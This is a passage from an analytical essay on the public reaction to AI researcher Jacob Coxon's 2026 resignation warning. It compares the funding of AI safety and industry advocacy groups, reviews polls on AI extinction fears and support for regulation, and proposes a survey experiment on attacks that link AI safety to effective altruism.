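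Goertzel thinks Coxon's career followed a known strategy, because 80,000 Hours used to advise ambitious young people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. Coxon may have followed that advice. But he spent those years making AI more capable, because he worked on pretraining, in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text. If he had wanted only a platform for campaigning, he could have found a job that contributed less to what he feared.

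Publicity alone also doesn't easily explain the size of the reaction. Fortune counted at least four similar warnings from more senior people since 2023. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts Coxon's 169 million views at 28 times those of Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after helping to lead its work on controlling superhuman AI. That implies about six million views for Leike.

The movement's network of donors and campaign groups does not by itself explain why Coxon's post spread so much further than Leike's. The network was already active in 2024, and Leike was far better known than Coxon. The campaign groups and donors may have had better publicists by 2026, but the July break-ins had also given people a concrete reason to listen. Two posts are a very small sample, and what goes viral is partly luck.

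The best evidence that the warning was sincere comes from Coxon's former colleagues. Fortune (2026) reported that two serving Anthropic employees, one of them Evan Hubinger, had publicly confirmed parts of it. paddo quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Sacks would answer that Anthropic profits from fear of AI, but Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He does stand to gain a new career, since he told Time that he hoped to do public work like that of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario.

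### Sums and disclosure on both sides

The known sums do not measure the same thing, and some of the most interesting ones are missing.

| Group | Side | Money | Who supplied it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Safety | Nearly $490 million in 2025 for long-term and existential risk | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna | The share that pays for persuading the public |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety | Up to $8 million for Protect What's Human | The institute | Whether the paid creators disclosed their fees |
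| Public First | Safety | About $15 million on one New York primary | Mostly Anthropic | Its other donors |
| Hossenfelder's would-be client | Safety message | Not known | Not known | The client's identity |
| Leading the Future | Industry | More than $140 million in gifts and pledges | Brockman, Andreessen, Horowitz and others | Where over $30 million went after passing through new companies |
| Build American AI | Industry | At least $10 million promised for advertising | Not disclosed | Its donors |
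| Innovation Council Action | Industry | More than $100 million promised | Not disclosed | Its donors, and how much it has spent |

The industry's groups have announced far more money for elections and advertising than AI safety groups have. If the accusation is about who pays the experts that the public hears from, Coefficient Giving's grants are more relevant. In a single year they came to over three times what Leading the Future says it has raised. Most of that money went on research, training and policy work, but Coefficient Giving also funds campaign groups. The table has no equivalent figure for the AI companies, which employ thousands of experts and spend heavily on marketing and lobbying.

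AI safety advocates reply that their funding is mostly public, and Wang's investigation largely supports this. Wang found Encode's supporters on Encode's website, the Forecasting Research Institute's main donor on its transparency page, Hedley's history on LinkedIn and a public forum, and Adler's donation in election records. Build American AI and Innovation Council Action publish nothing comparable, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's statement that it gave Build American AI no money.

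However, the advocates' record is worse than that reply suggests. Public First has the same legal form as those two groups, so it is also a dark-money group. Anthropic announced its own donation, but Public First's other donors can stay anonymous. Jobs and Democracy PAC's main listed source of money is Public First, so anyone tracing that money must then find out who funds Public First. Critics of the AI industry rightly object to this kind of layered funding when Leading the Future uses it. As an AI company, Anthropic, the main donor, also has a commercial interest in the rules that its competitors have to follow.

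Another reply is that many people worried about AI have no tie to the movement. On 14 September Axios reported that Coxon would appear the next day at an event for "pro-human" AI with Bernie Sanders, from the left, and Bannon, from the right. The event was openly organised, but nobody could plausibly claim that effective altruists had recruited either politician to their philosophy. Public Citizen, a consumer group, also responded to Coxon's resignation, pointing out that he was not the first researcher to leave the industry over safety.

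Their agreement counts for more than agreement among four people with the same funder, because they start from different beliefs. Their views aren't fully independent, since politicians and consumer groups learn about AI partly from researchers the movement's donors support. But they also read about the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, and many of them had quarrels with technology companies long before effective altruists took an interest in AI.

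Nobody has yet traced a network of fake accounts to an AI safety group. The only known fake "doomer", John Doomer, worked for opponents of the AI safety movement. This is weak evidence that no such networks exist, because The Midas Project, which found the industry's fake accounts, has had much less reason to look for fakes among people who share its concerns. Philip Dowdell's search of tracked links could have identified only safety groups that hired Urban Legend. An investigator could start with People First and DEY., since both firms have clients who want the public to worry about AI.

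## Whether the attacks changed public opinion

In September 2026, most Americans were worried about AI and wanted the government to regulate it, despite officials' attacks on effective altruists. On 23 September, Forlini wrote that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its social media campaign. If so, the attacks had failed or backfired. The evidence was a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

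The poll is poor evidence that the attacks changed public opinion, because of its timing. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the London firm Public First, which is separate from the American political network of that name, questioned 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September. President Trump called the fear of AI a hoax on the 14th, and the Pentagon posted its slogan against effective altruism early that week, so many respondents probably answered before they could have seen either. A single poll also can't show whether opinion changed, because that requires asking the same question before and after the attacks.

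### Questions about extinction

The 63% consists of 17% who thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, as Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Three months earlier, the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters a blunter question, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, as Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

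The two polls asked different questions, so their results shouldn't be read as showing that fear more than doubled over the summer. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten would tell The Argument that it isn't likely, and might well tell Politico that the risk is moderate. Even Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose estimate of more than 10% made headlines, could have been counted in The Argument's unworried majority. The 37% who told Politico that the risk was significant or almost certain are a fairer comparison, though still a rough one.

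YouGov has asked about extinction more consistently. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov repeated the question that November, three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the figure was 43%, so the dismissal had not visibly increased concern. By March 2026 YouGov had also asked about "a technology" rather than AI, and 41% were concerned, though some of them may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

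The word "concerned" is ambiguous. It can mean that a person expects the disaster, or that they dread it however unlikely they think it is. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, has the highest figure, 73%, but this includes people who were only somewhat concerned that future AI could "potentially" threaten human survival.

| When | Who answered | What they said | Share |
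|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| By March 2026 | Adults | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
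| Released 30 September 2026 | Adults | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Only the first two rows use the same wording, and both date from 2023.

### Opinion and attention

Quinnipiac asked Americans both before and after the September wave whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In March, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September, the figure was 53%. On this measure, the public turned against AI well before Jacob Coxon resigned, and the September wave made no difference. Gallup (2026) likewise found that Americans' views of AI became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years, with the sharpest change among young adults. Fear of extinction could still have risen in September, since a person can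 expect AI to be useful in daily life and still fear that it will eventually kill everyone.

The importance people gave to the subject seems to have changed much more. In early 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters, though it had gained more than any other issue in the previous year. Johnston cites the firm's later polling as suggesting that AI gained more in a single week after Coxon's resignation than in the whole year before. AI could still be far behind the cost of living. But the jump fits Jain's June finding that a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI as one of their top two issues. Coxon probably got many people to take seriously something they already half believed.

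Support for regulation was also high before the September attacks on effective altruists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In March, 74% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that the government wasn't doing enough, up from 69% a year earlier. After the attacks, 86% told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% disagreed. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarises an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new rules. These questions also differ from one another, but if a campaign had turned the public against regulation, the answers would surely show some sign of it.

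Support for stopping AI altogether depends heavily on which other options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans wanted AI slowed rather than stopped. Campaigners for a pause who quote the 48% are probably counting many people who would accept a slowdown instead.

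The administration's main argument for speed, competition with China, persuades fewer people than the argument for control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted on 24–28 September. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

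### A split between the parties

Officials aimed much of the September campaign at conservatives, so any effect should be easiest to find among Republicans. By the end of the month, Republicans were less worried than Democrats. About three-quarters of Democrats in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters thought AI posed at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters.

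However, the split is older than the attacks. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov appears to have published this comparison in early September, so most of the gap had probably opened before the Pentagon posted anything. Liberals became more worried, while conservatives hardly changed. If a campaign to calm conservatives had caused the gap, conservative concern would have fallen.

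In October 2025 data, Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychological studies online, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict YouGov's results, because Clearer Thinking covered 16 worries, and liberals and conservatives may share most of them but not the fear of extinction.

Republicans weren't hostile to safety either. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 73% of Republicans gave safety priority over innovation, and 18% preferred innovation. Although 77% of Republicans approved of Trump as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and another 42% weren't sure. Those who weren't sure might have followed Trump once they learned what he thought, but finding out would have required polling them again.

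Two polls reported in September 2026 disagreed about which party had the advantage on AI, but this is weak evidence of a political swing. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported on 15 September that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more on the subject. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. Two pollsters with different methods can easily disagree by that much when voters have no firm view, and about four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party.

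### Two causes in the same weeks

Suppose a pollster had asked Politico's question in August as well, and the share who saw at least a moderate risk had risen from 55% to 63%. The attacks might still have worked, because Coxon's thread, the chief executives' calls to slow down and the attacks all came within days of each other, and the poll would measure only their combined effect. Invented figures can show how three quite different histories would lead to the same result.

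| If the attacks... | Before September | With the warnings alone | With warnings and attacks | Effect of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reassured people | 55% | 70% | 63% | −7 points |
| did nothing | 55% | 63% | 63% | 0 |
| backfired | 55% | 60% | 63% | +3 points |

Pollsters could fill in the second and fourth columns, but not the third, which covers what would have happened if Coxon had resigned and the officials had kept quiet. Forlini's inference holds only if the warnings alone would have had little effect, which is hard to believe given the reaction to Coxon.

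Comparing people who saw the attacks with people who didn't wouldn't show whether the attacks changed opinion. People who follow David Sacks on X saw far more of them than people who follow Bernie Sanders, but the two groups already disagreed about regulation. Daily polling would help somewhat. If concern had jumped after Coxon's thread on 8 September and then dipped when Trump spoke on the 14th, the dip would suggest that Trump had reassured people, although interest in most news stories fades within a week anyway.

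Whether the attacks worked may depend on whom they were meant to persuade. Johnston thinks they were working "in many ways", because the arguments had won over several politicians and the White House. Forlini was looking at the public. Both could be right, because a senator wavering over an AI bill may care more about what Sacks and the party's donors think than about a national poll, especially if few voters will choose a candidate on the issue.

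### What experiments have found

Researchers can separate causes by randomly assigning people to see different messages. If the groups are large, they will be similar in age, politics and other traits, so any later difference between them comes from the message or chance.

The largest relevant study tests one of the critics' arguments, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then compared how worried the groups were about each kind of harm.

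The catastrophic headlines raised participants' concern about catastrophe but did not change their concern about present harms such as biased systems, which should have fallen if the critics were right. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. The September polls have a similar ordering. In Quinnipiac's, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

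This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fearing extinction must leave them less worried about other problems. It is weaker evidence against the complaint that extinction risk takes money and political time away from those problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, points out that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A foundation that gives $10 million to research on extinction can't give the same $10 million to research on fraud, even if everyone is worried about both.

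If a few headlines in a survey can raise concern about catastrophe, Coxon's thread and weeks of news coverage very likely raised it in September too. This makes it more plausible that concern would have risen even without the attacks, but it doesn't help to estimate their effect.

Some evidence on messages that hide their origin comes from a German study of another subject. Thomas Zerback and colleagues (2021) found that online comments written to imitate a pro-Russian astroturfing campaign shifted readers' opinions and made them less certain. Warning readers in general terms about such campaigns didn't protect them. Rebutting the specific arguments in advance did, but the protection had worn off two weeks later. If AI is similar, telling readers that someone may have paid for the posts they see would do little good, and answering the posts' arguments in advance would do more. But opinions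 about Russia may be harder or easier to shift than opinions about a movement most people have never heard of.

### Testing the label

Hoes and Gilardi varied what participants read about AI but left out the people giving the warnings. The September attacks mostly targeted those people by tying AI safety to effective altruism. A fairly simple experiment could test whether this works. All participants would first read the same short news story, in which a researcher leaves an AI company and calls for independent testing. The next step would differ by group.

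| Group | What it reads after the story |
|---|---|
| Story only | Nothing |
| Neutral label | A sentence saying that many people who hold this view are effective altruists, with a one-line description of the movement |
| Attack without the label | A post calling "AI doomers" a cult that wants to hold America back |
| Attack with the label | The same post, with "effective altruists" in place of "AI doomers" |

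If the two groups that read an attack ended up equally hostile to independent testing, the insult would explain their hostility, and naming the movement would have added nothing. If the neutral label alone reduced support, the association with effective altruism would hurt AI safety even without an attack. That seems unlikely, because most people who didn't know the movement liked Rethink Priorities' description of it, but they might like an opponent's description much less. A fifth group could read the labelled attack with a note that an organisation funded by AI investors had paid for it.

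Afterwards, all participants would say whether they supported independent testing, whether they would pause AI development, and whether they thought the researcher was sincere. The last question matters because sincerity is what the attackers most want people to doubt. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders believed their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The researchers should ask the same questions two weeks later to see whether the effect fades.

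Where opinion is split about evenly, as it is on a pause, the experiment would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. Four groups would take about 6,300 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Testing whether the attack moved Republicans five points more than Democrats would take about 3,100 people from each party in each group, or some 12,500 people to compare just two of the groups.

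Survey participants read a message once, because they are paid to. In September, people saw the attacks repeatedly, often from a president or podcast host they already trusted. The researchers could get closer to these conditions by attributing the post to Trump for half of the participants, though they would have to tell everyone afterwards that he hadn't written it.

Researchers should also run the experiment soon. So few adults had heard of effective altruism in early 2025 that almost any participant would have had no opinion of the label. After a few more months of headlines about cults and shrimp welfare, many people in the story-only group may already have read the attack.
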